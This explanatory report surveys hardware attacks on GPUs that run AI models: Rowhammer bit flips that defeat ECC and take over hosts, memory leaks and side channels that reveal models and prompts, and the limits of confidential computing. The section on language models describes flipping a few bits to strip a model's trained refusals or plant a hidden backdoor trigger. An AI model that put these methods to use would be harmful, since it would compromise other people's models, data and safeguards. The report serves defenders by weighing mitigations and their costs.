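Recording the worst of 50 attempts favours the attacker, but the attack rarely needed that many. With one of the damaging flips, eight attempts on average were enough to destroy over 99% of a model's accuracy. The result agrees with an earlier simulation, *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), which, according to Lin and colleagues, found that one flip in the first exponent bit could cut accuracy by up to 99% and that almost half of a network's weights were vulnerable. The GPUHammer attack failed on models with 32-bit weights because none of the eight weak cells lined up with the bit that mattered.

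### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

A victim would quickly notice if a model's answers became no better than chance. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attacks a more useful target, the page tables, which the GPU uses to translate a program's addresses into physical locations in memory. These tables keep programs from accessing one another's data, but NVIDIA's GPUs store them in the same memory as everything else. Flipping the right bit can make one of the attacker's addresses point to a page table. The attacker's program can then rewrite its own entries in the table to read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

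The team did this on an A6000 with ECC off. It copied secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and weights from a language model. It also changed a single branch in the machine code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero. This sabotage is harder to find than a corrupted weight, because an owner who compared the weights with a clean copy would see no difference. It would also affect every model that used the altered code.

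The attack then spread from the GPU to the host. Many computers have an IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. NVIDIA's driver has to leave some of that memory open to the GPU, and it used values from there without checking them properly. By writing false values there, the team made the driver corrupt the operating system's memory. This gave an ordinary co-tenant the operator's full control of the host, even with the IOMMU on.

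A user who doesn't share the GPU is also at risk, because the attack can start from any program on the card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gives the example of a package that a training script downloads from the internet. The driver flaws aren't specific to the A6000 either. Lin and colleagues confirmed that the step from GPU to host also worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4, though they simulated the bit flips because they could not produce real ones on those chips.

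Two other teams took over host computers through GPU memory at about the same time, with attacks called GDDRHammer and GeForge. According to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, both required the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings. GDDRHammer, from the University of North Carolina and Georgia Tech, produced many more bit flips than GPUHammer. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the GDDRHammer team later said the RTX 3060, a consumer card, was also vulnerable.

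### Why ECC worked, and how GPUThor defeated it

ECC stopped all four attacks, and NVIDIA had been recommending it since July 2025. With so few flips, this was good advice. On these cards, researchers believe that each block of 16 bytes has its own check bits, so an attacker needs at least two flips in the same block. If n flips fall at random among W blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is roughly

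n² / (2W)

A gigabyte contains about 67 million blocks. GDDRHammer, with 758 flips per gigabyte, would produce about 0.004 double flips per gigabyte, or 0.2 on a 48 GB card. But the number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so 100 times as many flips would produce 10,000 times as many double flips.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to hammer rows up to 6.6 times as intensely as GPUHammer had. The table shows their comparison of the five attacks, all with ECC off.

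| Attack | Card | Flips per bank | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2.0 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 94.8 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 377,552 |

GPUThor's per-gigabyte figures are extrapolated from four banks on each card, which hold a quarter or half of a gigabyte. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* reports 129 flips per bank for GDDRHammer instead of 94.8, but GPUThor produced dozens of times more by either count. GPUThor's highest rate is close to the 550,000 flips per gigabyte of Blacksmith, a leading attack on ordinary computer memory. The Next Web reports that taking over a host took 21.9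 hours from start to finish with GPUHammer's methods and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor.

The formula predicts about 335 double flips for the banks the team tested. The team counted 387, including 306 on the A5000. It also counted two triple flips. The flips therefore seem to fall more or less at random, and double flips occur mainly because there are so many flips. ECC could still have repaired more than 99% of the flips, but an attacker who can cause tens of thousands needs only a few that ECC cannot repair.

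Lin and colleagues could test the attack with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards offered no way to enable it. They caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until somebody resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system, so an attacker could keep the card out of service for up to a quarter of the time. (The Next Web reports one reset every two hours on the A6000, half the rate in the paper.) The team estimated that the A5000 would have one such error every 20 minutes, enough to keep it out of service for up to half the time. The A6000 also retires damaged rows and replaces them with spares. After less than a day of hammering, a bank ran out of spares and the card reported itself as defective.

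The team also took over the host with ECC on. In one case, ECC miscorrected a triple flip without raising an alarm, and the attack worked even with the IOMMU on. Double flips also worked, but only with the IOMMU off. The GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop its programs after it detects an uncorrectable error, and the final steps of the attack take less than one. Preparation took about four days, and gaining control of the GPU's memory then took less than two minutes. The Next Web says the takeover works on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the team demonstrated it only on its own A6000, with no other users on the card.

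### What flips can do to a language model

The models in the GPUHammer test are small image classifiers, and the evidence on language models is thinner. *PrisonBreak* (2025), by Coalson, Woo and colleagues, reports that an attacker can undo a language model's trained refusals of harmful requests by flipping at most 25 well-chosen bits. For scale, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits. *GPUBreach*, by Lin and colleagues, lists this attack among the Rowhammer attacks demonstrated on GPUs, so the finding does not seem to rest on simulated flips alone.

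Removing refusals should be harder than destroying accuracy. An attacker who only wants to make a model useless can usually do so by corrupting a random weight. To change one behaviour without affecting the rest, the attacker has to know which bits matter, which in practice probably requires a copy of the weights. Models with published weights are therefore easier targets. The attacker also needs memory cells that flip in the right direction at the right places, and these should be easier to find with GPUThor because it produces many more flips. If the model still answered ordinary questions well, its operator might not notice the change for a long time.

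A backdoor would be even harder to notice, because this hidden change makes a network misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), by Li, Meng and colleagues, claims that flipping one bit can be enough to plant a backdoor. Most researchers who have used Rowhammer to flip bits in models have worked on the host's memory, where weak cells are easier to find, so their results show how fragile networks are but not how easily an attacker could corrupt one on a GPU.

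GPUBreach may be the greater danger to language models, because it does not depend on finding a sensitive weight. An attacker who controls the GPU's memory can copy the whole model or rewrite as much of it as they like.

### Which chips are at risk

The Toronto group's own experiments produced flips on only four NVIDIA workstation cards, all with GDDR6 memory and from the Ampere generation, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. The RTX 3060 belongs to that generation too. With GPUThor, Lin and colleagues found no flips on newer cards with GDDR6, on an RTX 4090 with a faster variant called GDDR6X, or on an A30, a server card with HBM.

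The type of memory alone does not determine whether a GPU is vulnerable to bit flips. The A10, a server card from the Ampere generation, has GDDR6 but showed no flips either. The GPUHammer website suggests that such differences may come from the memory's manufacturer, the individual chip or conditions such as temperature. According to the site, researchers have tested so few GPUs because the memory is soldered to the card and can't be swapped like the modules in an ordinary computer.

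Most large models run on chips with HBM, and nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on those when GPUBreach appeared. The GPUThor tests later in 2026 did not change that. HBM cells can flip, though. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests that attached HBM2 directly to special test equipment and found a threshold of around 20,000 activations, less than twice the A6000's. But nobody has shown how to make the cells flip from a program running on a GPU. The searches have also been small, with the GPUThor team testing one gigabyte on each of the other cards. Many newer memory chips also have built-in ECC, which can repair single flips before anyone sees them.

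The GPUHammer tests found no flips on the A100. GPUThor notes that the A100 uses the same class of ECC as the workstation cards, so a triple flip could get past it in the same way if somebody could cause one. For now, the known danger is mainly to people who run models on workstations or rent workstation cards in the cloud. Sims notes that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack in real use.

### Defences and what they cost

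NVIDIA cannot repair the memory in cards it has already sold. In 2025 it advised owners to turn on ECC. Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC built into the memory chips use it automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. The Toronto group told NVIDIA about GPUThor in April 2026, and NVIDIA published new guidance in August. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, summarises the guidance in a bulletin. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but together with the IOMMU and not as a complete defence. A new driver does not fully solve the problem either. NVIDIA also advises owners to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, to review how they share GPUs, and to use data-centre products where they need more assurance.

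*GPUHammer* reports that turning on ECC on an A6000 cut memory bandwidth by up to 12% and made machine-learning programs run 3 to 10% slower. The check bits also take up about 6% of the memory, or 3 GB on this card. Memory-bound work, such as writing text for one user, should slow down most. The slowdown and lost memory help explain why some providers leave ECC off. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out workstation cards with ECC disabled by default.

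Watching for errors helps, because a sudden rise in corrected flips is a sign of hammering. But the card's error count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a miscorrected triple flip does not trigger the replacement of a damaged row. Separating customers is more dependable. NVIDIA's partitioning system, Multi-Instance GPU, keeps two customers' data out of the same bank, which Lin and colleagues say blocks the attack on another customer's model. The GPUBreach team, however, lists the effect of partitioning on its own attack as unknown.

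Software changes could make a takeover harder. NVIDIA could keep page tables in a part of memory separate from data that users control, and its driver could treat everything it receives from the GPU as untrusted. The second change would protect the host even if an attacker had already taken over the GPU.

Better protection against the flips themselves would require new hardware:

- Chipkill, a stronger form of ECC, can recover data even when a whole memory chip fails. It would repair many of the multiple flips that GPUThor caused, but it needs more memory and bandwidth than the present code.
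- Per-row activation counting keeps a count for every row, so that heavy use of one row cannot escape notice. A related method, refresh management, gives the memory extra time to refresh rows after many activations. Some GDDR6X chips already use it, which may be why the RTX 4090 showed no flips.
- Cryptographic integrity checks store a short code with each piece of data, calculated with a secret key. However many bits an attacker flips, the code will almost certainly no longer match. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues argue that such checks on page tables would stop their attack completely.

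Counting and refresh management would prevent most flips, and integrity checks would catch those that still occurred. Engineers designed most of these methods for CPU memory, and Lin and colleagues say that no one has yet explored how much they would slow a GPU.

### Ordinary software flaws

An attacker may not need Rowhammer. Cloud customers often run their programs in containers, which keep programs apart but share the host's operating system and its GPU driver. A bug in the driver, or in the software that connects a container to the GPU, can let a program escape and take over the host. This does the same harm as GPUBreach but doesn't require memory vulnerable to Rowhammer or days of preparation. GPUBreach also relied on driver flaws to get from the GPU to the host. The paper also cites earlier flaws in the drivers for Arm's Mali and Qualcomm's Adreno mobile graphics chips, which let ordinary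 apps corrupt the operating system's memory.

The programs that serve models have bugs too. In August 2026, the Canadian Cyber Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* listed vulnerabilities in Triton Inference Server, NVIDIA's software for running trained models, and urged users to install the updates. Owners can fix a software flaw this way within hours of learning about it, but a card with vulnerable memory stays vulnerable for as long as it is in use.

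## Can a model or its users' data leak through a shared chip?

Yes, in two ways. Some chips let a program read data that an earlier program left in memory, which can reveal nearly a whole conversation. On other chips the attacker can't read the data directly, but the victim's work slows the attacker's program or changes the chip's power use in a pattern that depends on the data. Such a pattern is called a side channel. Side channels have mostly revealed less, such as which model is running or how long its answers are, although some recent attacks go further. Neither method requires the attacker to flip a bit or take over the driver.

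### Data left behind in memory

A GPU runs a model as a long series of short programs called kernels, each of which does one step, such as a matrix multiplication. While a kernel runs, each of the GPU's processors keeps the numbers it is using in a small area called local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs do not clear this memory between kernels, even when the next kernel belongs to someone else. On those GPUs, another user of the same chip can read the leftover data with a program of fewer than ten lines and no special rights.

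The test used an AMD RX 7900 XT, a desktop card with 84 processors, each with 64 KB of local memory, or 5.5 MB in total. The victim was chatting with a public model of 7 billion parameters and about 33 layers. Copying the local memory once per layer gave the attacker 181 MB for each query. About 80 MB of this was weights, which was far too little to copy the model but enough to identify it, and the attacker could then download the rest. Reconstructing the reply required much less data. At the last layer, the GPU multiplies 4 KB of numbers from the conversation by 128 MB of weights to choose the next token. The attacker stole the 4 KB, multiplied it by the downloaded weights and got the same token.

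The stolen replies were easy to read, with some tokens missing, repeated or replaced by similar ones. Sorensen and Khlaaf give examples but no error rate. They also made the attack easier by replacing the chat program's matrix routine with a more conventional one that holds all 4 KB in local memory at once. The method would not work on a secret model, because the attacker needs the weights of the last layer.

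The two researchers tested 11 phones, tablets and computers with GPUs from seven vendors. They found the flaw in products from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, and Google found it in some GPUs from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and two tests on Intel hardware found nothing. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks in NVIDIA's GPUs, which may be why NVIDIA had already dealt with the problem.

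*LeftoverLocals* (2024), a post by Trail of Bits, the security firm where both researchers worked, made the flaw public on 16 January. TechRepublic reported that all four affected vendors had released some remedy, but the fixes were incomplete. By 1 February, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked in January. Qualcomm and Imagination had issued updates, and AMD was still working out what to do.

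### Why computing leaves traces

The simplest side channel is timing. A language model generates one token at a time, so anyone who can tell when the chip starts and stops can estimate the length of the answer. A co-tenant can learn this through contention, without access to the victim's data, by timing their own program's reads. Caches, links and memory controllers can serve only so many requests at once, so those reads slow down whenever the victim is using the same part.

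Power use depends on the numbers themselves. A circuit uses energy when it switches between 0 and 1, and the power this takes is roughly

P ≈ a × C × V² × f

where f is the clock rate, V the supply voltage, C the capacitance of the circuits and a the share of them that switch in each cycle. Different weights or inputs switch different circuits, which changes a. The changing current also creates an electromagnetic field, which an antenna near the chip can pick up.

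All these signals are noisy, but averaging n measurements of the same event shrinks random noise by a factor of √n. A model's weights are the same in every run, so an attacker can average over thousands of runs. The chip normally processes a user's prompt only once, so the attacker gets only one measurement of it.

### Between partitions of one GPU

Multi-Instance GPU, NVIDIA's partitioning system, also divides the cache, which NVIDIA presents as a defence against cache attacks. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues found a gap in the H100's partitioning. When a program in one partition runs a memory barrier, an instruction that makes its earlier reads and writes finish before later ones begin, certain reads in the other partitions slow slightly. The delay is at most a few dozen clock cycles in a read that takes about 1,570. The H100 issues a barrier every time a program starts a kernel,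 and a single run of a small language model started 19,000 kernels.

An attacker in another partition can therefore track the timing of the victim's kernels. Gu and colleagues used this timing to identify which of 20 language models the victim was running, with an F1 score of 94%. (F1 combines the share of identifications that are right with the share of cases that the attacker finds.) On GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they also identified the exact number of tokens in the reply 97.4% of the time, for replies of 30 to 100 tokens. Prefill starts kernels less often than decode, so on some models an attacker can also estimate the length of the prompt. A long prompt with a short reply suggests that the user asked for a summary.

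The attack also worked on the H200 but not on the older A100, where starting a kernel does not trigger a barrier. Gu and colleagues told NVIDIA about it in June 2025. The company gave them no details of a fix for the H100's generation but said its newer Blackwell chips isolate partitions better, which weakens the signal.

### Between separate GPUs

A customer who rents a whole GPU may still share links and host memory with other customers in the same server. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs. An attacker on one GPU could tell which of 18 programs, including deep-learning models, a victim was running on another GPU in the same machine, with an F1 score of up to 97.8%.

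Zhang and colleagues also ran tests on a commercial cloud, Google's, which few such studies do. Two virtual machines with their own V100 GPUs had an active NVLink connection between them, and the traffic counters on one side included data from the other. From these counters, the attacker could recognise which 3D character the victim was drawing, with an F1 score above 88%. NVIDIA had released a driver update that can block access to the counters, but the attacker could install an older driver in their own virtual machine. They did not test later generations of NVLink or the switches in current machines, so the leak may not exist there.

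*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a leak that needs no link between the GPUs. Two GPUs in a server often use the same controller to reach the host's memory. The IOMMU keeps its address tables in that memory and must look up any page it has not used recently. A victim that moves data across many pages causes many lookups, which delay the attacker's reads. At a fixed rate of 4 gigabytes a second, the delay was 80 nanoseconds longer when the victim spread its data widely than when it kept reusing a small area.

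Song and colleagues used the length of each slow period to estimate the length of a language model's replies. The estimates ranked the replies by length almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99, on models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers could also detect refusals with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%, where guessing would score 50%, but this works only if refusals are shorter than ordinary answers. The attack also failed on about a third of new runs because the attacker could not tell where one request ended and the next began. Turning off the IOMMU removed the signal, but NVIDIA recommends using it to protect against Rowhammer.

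### From memory patterns to prompts

Of these attacks, *SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) came closest to reading a prompt. The attacker shares an unpartitioned GPU with a model that uses sparse attention, a shortcut for long prompts in which the model uses only the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. The prompt therefore affects which parts of the KV cache the model reads. The attacker infers those reads from contention for the GPU's cache and its store of recent address translations, then guesses the prompt using a classifier they trained on their own queries.

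On average, the attack correctly identified 90.9% of the prompt's attributes and 87.3% of the reply's tokens. In medical queries, it picked the patient's illness from 60 possibilities correctly 80 to 99% of the time, depending on the model and the type of sparse attention. Random guessing would be right less than 2% of the time.

The conditions favoured the attacker, who chose each token from a limited list prepared in advance for that kind of conversation. Every request had to begin with the same public text, and the model's layout in memory had to stay unchanged after the attacker calibrated the attack. A clinic's chatbot with a standard opening text might meet these conditions, but a general assistant would be much harder to attack.

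Users can also spy on one another without running any code on the chip. Many providers keep the KV cache of recent prompts and reuse it when a new prompt begins the same way, so the first token arrives sooner. Chen and colleagues list two attacks, PromptPeek and InputSnatch, that use this difference in timing to learn whether the server already has part of a prompt in its cache. The attack in *Whisper Leak* (2025) uses only the size and timing of a service's network traffic, so even a dedicated chip would not stop it. OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft, xAI and Meta worked with the researchers to address the problem.

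### Power and electromagnetic emission

The best-known attack through emissions targets Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running models on local devices. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues measured the chip's electromagnetic field while it ran image models such as ResNet-50. They recovered the settings of every layer, including its type, size, number of filters and activation function. According to NC State, the researchers' university, earlier attacks failed on models the attacker had not seen. This one worked because the researchers built up their reference signals during the attack instead of using a classifier trained beforehand.

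AlphaGalileo's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* says the method recreated a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy. That overstates the result, because the underlying paper is about recovering a model's settings. A thief would know the network's structure but would still have to train it.

*BarraCUDA* (2023) reports that GPUs in small devices leak the model weights themselves, and cites earlier work that used power measurements to extract parameters from AI accelerators built on reprogrammable chips. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered inputs from an Edge TPU's emissions. This is a privacy risk because such chips may process faces or medical images. They consider such hardware attacks unfeasible in a data centre, which is fair for an ordinary cloud customer, who cannot get near the chip. A technician could get close enough, but the many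 circuits working at once in a large accelerator would probably make the signal much harder to read.

### Architecture, weights and prompts

A model's architecture is the easiest of these to steal because it takes little information to describe. Losing it also does the least harm. A stolen architecture can save a competitor some design work, and knowing which model a victim runs helps an attacker choose inputs that exploit that model's weaknesses.

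The weights are far more valuable, but most side channels are too slow to leak so many of them. In a covert channel, a program on the victim's side reads the data and deliberately signals it to the attacker. Three of the studies measured how fast such a channel can run. The table shows how long each channel would take to send a 256-bit encryption key and a model with 70 billion one-byte weights.

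| Study | Shared part | Bits a second | 256-bit key | 70 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Host memory | 20 | 13 seconds | 890 years |
| Gu and colleagues | Partitioned GPU | 1,570 | 0.2 seconds | 11 years |
| Zhang and colleagues | NVLink | 70,590 | 0.004 seconds | 92 days |

The NVLink figure is not corrected for transmission errors, which affected almost 5% of the bits. Without an accomplice, an attacker would normally learn much less. These channels therefore threaten keys and other short secrets, but someone who wants a large model's weights would do better to break into the host.

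A prompt is short enough to leak through a slow channel, but it appears only once and could contain almost anything, so most attacks recover its length or topic rather than its text. Revealing the topic can still do serious harm if it is an illness or a lawsuit, and a leaked medical history, unlike a leaked key, can't be replaced.

### Would the attacks work in a commercial cloud?

The attacker first has to get onto the same hardware. Sorensen and Khlaaf think large cloud providers are unlikely to let customers share a GPU without strict partitioning. But *PAGE404* (2026) cites research showing practical ways to get onto the same cloud machine as a victim. It also notes that the strictest separation available on Arm-based servers gives each customer a partition and a container, but all customers still share one GPU driver. On other servers, customers can have virtual GPUs with separate drivers,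 but these can leak too. Jin, Guo and Zhang carried out two attacks between virtual machines on the same GPU by exploiting contention for the GPU's cache of recent address translations.

Busy servers are harder to spy on. When a model answers a batch of requests together, the attacker in Gu and colleagues' study can see when replies end but not whose they are. Batching therefore gives users of large providers some privacy, but Gu and colleagues say that customers who rent a small partition often process one request at a time. Noise from other tenants also makes spying harder. When two of them each started 3,000 kernels a second, the channel's capacity fell by half, though the channel still worked.

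The attack through host memory applies more narrowly, to models that are too big for the GPU's memory and constantly write data to the host. When Song and colleagues tried it on vLLM and LMCache, software that companies use to serve models, the traffic came in bursts and the signal was too weak to use.

The language models in these studies are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The attackers could practise on the same models first, and none of the studies attacked a very large model spread over many chips. The most realistic risk is to customers who run a small, well-known model on a partition or a single rented GPU. For people who use a large chat service, shared prompt caches and network traffic are probably a greater danger than contention inside the chip.

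### What the defences cost

Clearing local memory stops attacks on leftover data only if the GPU runs the victim's kernel and the erasure as one uninterrupted step. One driver for AMD GPUs already erased local memory, but it used a separate kernel, and an attacker's kernel could run before it. Sorensen and Khlaaf expect the combined step to slow programs somewhat but give no figure. Clearing main memory between customers is quick. At full bandwidth, an H100 could overwrite all 80 gigabytes in about 24 milliseconds. Clearing memory does not stop side-channel attacks.

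Partitioning stops most earlier cache attacks, because the attacker and the victim no longer compete for the same cache space. However, they still share barriers and the PCIe link to the host. Partitioning can also waste capacity, since each customer gets a fixed share of the chip. Splitting an H100 seven ways also leaves each customer with little memory.

A customer with a dedicated machine also pays for its idle time. A cheaper option is to give customers GPUs that use different memory controllers. In Song and colleagues' tests, this reduced the delay from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one. It limits where the provider can place each customer, but nobody has to change the model.

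Programmers of encryption software often write constant-time code, which takes the same time to run whatever the secret is. For a language model, this would mean padding every reply to the same length. If replies were spread evenly between 30 and 100 tokens, padding them all to 100 would make the model generate about 54% more tokens. Song and colleagues tried a more limited version that evens out the victim's use of host memory, and their attacker could then do no better than guess.

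Adding noise can also help, especially for a prompt that the attacker sees only once. Gu and colleagues suggest renting a second partition just to issue barriers at random, which means paying for hardware that does no useful work. Combining kernels into fewer, longer ones would also hide the timing pattern, but engineers would have to rewrite a lot of code, and some of the libraries are closed-source. Chen and colleagues tried making sparse attention partly random, which made both their attack and the model less accurate.

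Encrypting the chip's memory and links does not hide how long a computation takes. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, says researchers have not yet systematically studied what attention patterns and KV-cache reads reveal in these environments.

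## How much protection does confidential computing give?

Confidential computing protects well against an operator who attacks through software, but much less well against one who opens the server. It runs a program in an area of the machine that the hardware encrypts and closes off, so that the operator cannot read or change what is inside. The customer can also request signed proof from the hardware that the protection is on. NVIDIA introduced this for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In October 2025, researchers showed that they could forge part of that proof with a device costing less than $1,000.

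### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

Encrypting data in storage and in transit cannot hide weights and prompts from the operator, because the chip has to decrypt both before it can use them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem in theory, since it allows arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown at up to 10,000 times. At that rate, an H100 that normally generates 48 tokens a second would need about three and a half minutes per token. Homomorphic encryption also gives no assurance that the operator ran the right calculation. Confidential computing lets the chip work on readable data at nearly full speed and tries to prevent anyone else from reading it.

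### A confidential session, step by step

NVIDIA's GPUs depend on the host processor for part of the protection. The processor has to run a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory it encrypts with a key that the operator's software cannot access. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The customer's programs and the GPU driver run inside this virtual machine, so an intruder who breaks into it can also reach everything on the GPU.

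The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. Small controllers inside the GPU then start one after another, and each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage's firmware before running it. The GPU also blocks the host from most of the GPU's memory and control registers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested the register restrictions by reading all 4.2 million register addresses of an H100 from the host. Nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and no public document explains what those registers do.

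Next, the driver and the GPU agree on a secret over a link that the operator can watch. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which in its simplest form needs a public number g and a large public prime p. The driver picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p. The GPU picks b and sends g^b mod p. Each side raises what it received to the power of its own secret, and both get the same result:

(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^(ab) mod p

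The operator sees the two numbers in transit but cannot in practice work out a or b. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 session keys from the shared secret, for different engines and directions of data transfer.

An impostor could also complete this exchange, so the customer needs attestation as well. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory and issues a certificate for it. At start-up, the GPU derives a second key from this secret key and hashes of its firmware, which are short fingerprints that change if the firmware does. It uses the second key to sign a report containing up to 64 such fingerprints, called measurements.

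The customer's checking program, the verifier, first checks a chain of five certificates, each signed with the key of the one above, up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so a malicious driver cannot substitute a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the others. It then checks the signature on the report and compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. The GPU fails the check if any measurement differs.

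The processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine, and the customer should check both reports before sending the key that decrypts the weights. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU runs no customer programs until attestation succeeds.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's memory directly, so the driver encrypts each piece of data with a session key and puts it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it. The encryption uses a counter, so the same data looks different every time, and adds a tag that reveals any change. If the operator resends an old message, the counter no longer matches and the GPU rejects it. When the session ends, the GPU wipes its memory and destroys the keys.

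Confidential computing still leaks some information. Gu and colleagues traced several kinds of traffic between the driver and an H100. They found that encrypted commands had readable headers and that transfer times gave some indication of how much data was moving. An operator might also be able to reorder, repeat or drop some commands by altering unprotected pointers. The researchers found no way to read weights or prompts, but these travel through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA driver, which the researchers could not inspect. Customers therefore have to trust NVIDIA that the most important path is secure.

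### Hopper and Blackwell compared

Blackwell's main improvement on Hopper is in protecting data that moves between GPUs.

| Where data could leak | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Host link (PCIe) | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | The same, with hardware for a faster method |
| Links between GPUs (NVLink) | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Switches between GPUs | Can read the data | Cannot read the data |
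| GPU memory (HBM) | Not encrypted | Probably not encrypted, but sources disagree |

On Hopper, a customer can use eight GPUs in one protected virtual machine, but data travels between them over NVLink unencrypted. A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, confirms this and adds that Blackwell has dedicated circuits to encrypt the links at close to full speed. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* extends the claim to a whole rack of its newest chips, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

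Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its main memory, HBM. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 adds HBM encryption, but they could not get one to test. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe data in GPU memory as encrypted, though they measured speed and did not audit security. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, say that HBM stays readable. Verma and Drean are probably right, because NVIDIA's white paper presents NVLink encryption as new in Blackwell and mentions no such change for HBM. The confusion may come from the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with separate memory chips on the circuit board, on which NVIDIA does encrypt the traffic between GPU and memory.

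The faster method for the host link would let the GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted connection, with no bounce buffer. It needs support from the processor, the GPU and the operating system. Gu and colleagues report that both generations still used bounce buffers with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, and that Linux gained its first support for the new method in February 2026.

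### What the protection costs

NVIDIA says that inference in confidential mode reaches up to 98% of normal speed. Independent tests have come close to that, but with some models only after engineers adapted the software to confidential mode.

| Study | Hardware | Model and task | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B, inference | 4.4–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B, inference, standard software | 1.7–2.8% |
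| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, inference, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, inference, adapted software | About 1%, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, inference, adapted software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, inference, adapted software | About 3% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6, inference, standard software | 30–48% |
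| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Two models of 41 and 43 billion parameters, training | 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning | 21–30% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuning | 18–32% |

Confidential mode barely affects the arithmetic. The delays come from communication, and above all from the commands that the host sends to start work on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each one took about 12 microseconds longer. A 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands per step, which predicts a delay of

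185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

The measured step time rose from 4.5 to 6.8 ms. Larger batches spread this delay over more requests. Recording the commands once and having the GPU replay them, as Chen did on ordinary GPUs, removes most of the delay.

Confidential mode also slows standard software when it fetches each finished token. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the last one is copied to the host, but in confidential mode the copy holds up the scheduling program and the GPU sits idle. NVIDIA's adapted software gives the copying to a separate worker, which is the main reason it loses 1% on a single B200 while standard software loses 39%. Nemotron-3-Super lost little even with standard software, because each of its steps depends on the one before and the GPU cannot start early in either mode.

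Splitting a model over several GPUs adds overhead that software cannot fully remove. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10% less bandwidth when GPUs combined their results over encrypted NVLink, and the performance loss on MiniMax-M2.7 rose to 14% when replies were short. Loading a model is also slower: at the roughly 10 GB a second they measured for large transfers, 70 GB of weights would take seven seconds to reach the GPU instead of the usual 1.5 seconds.

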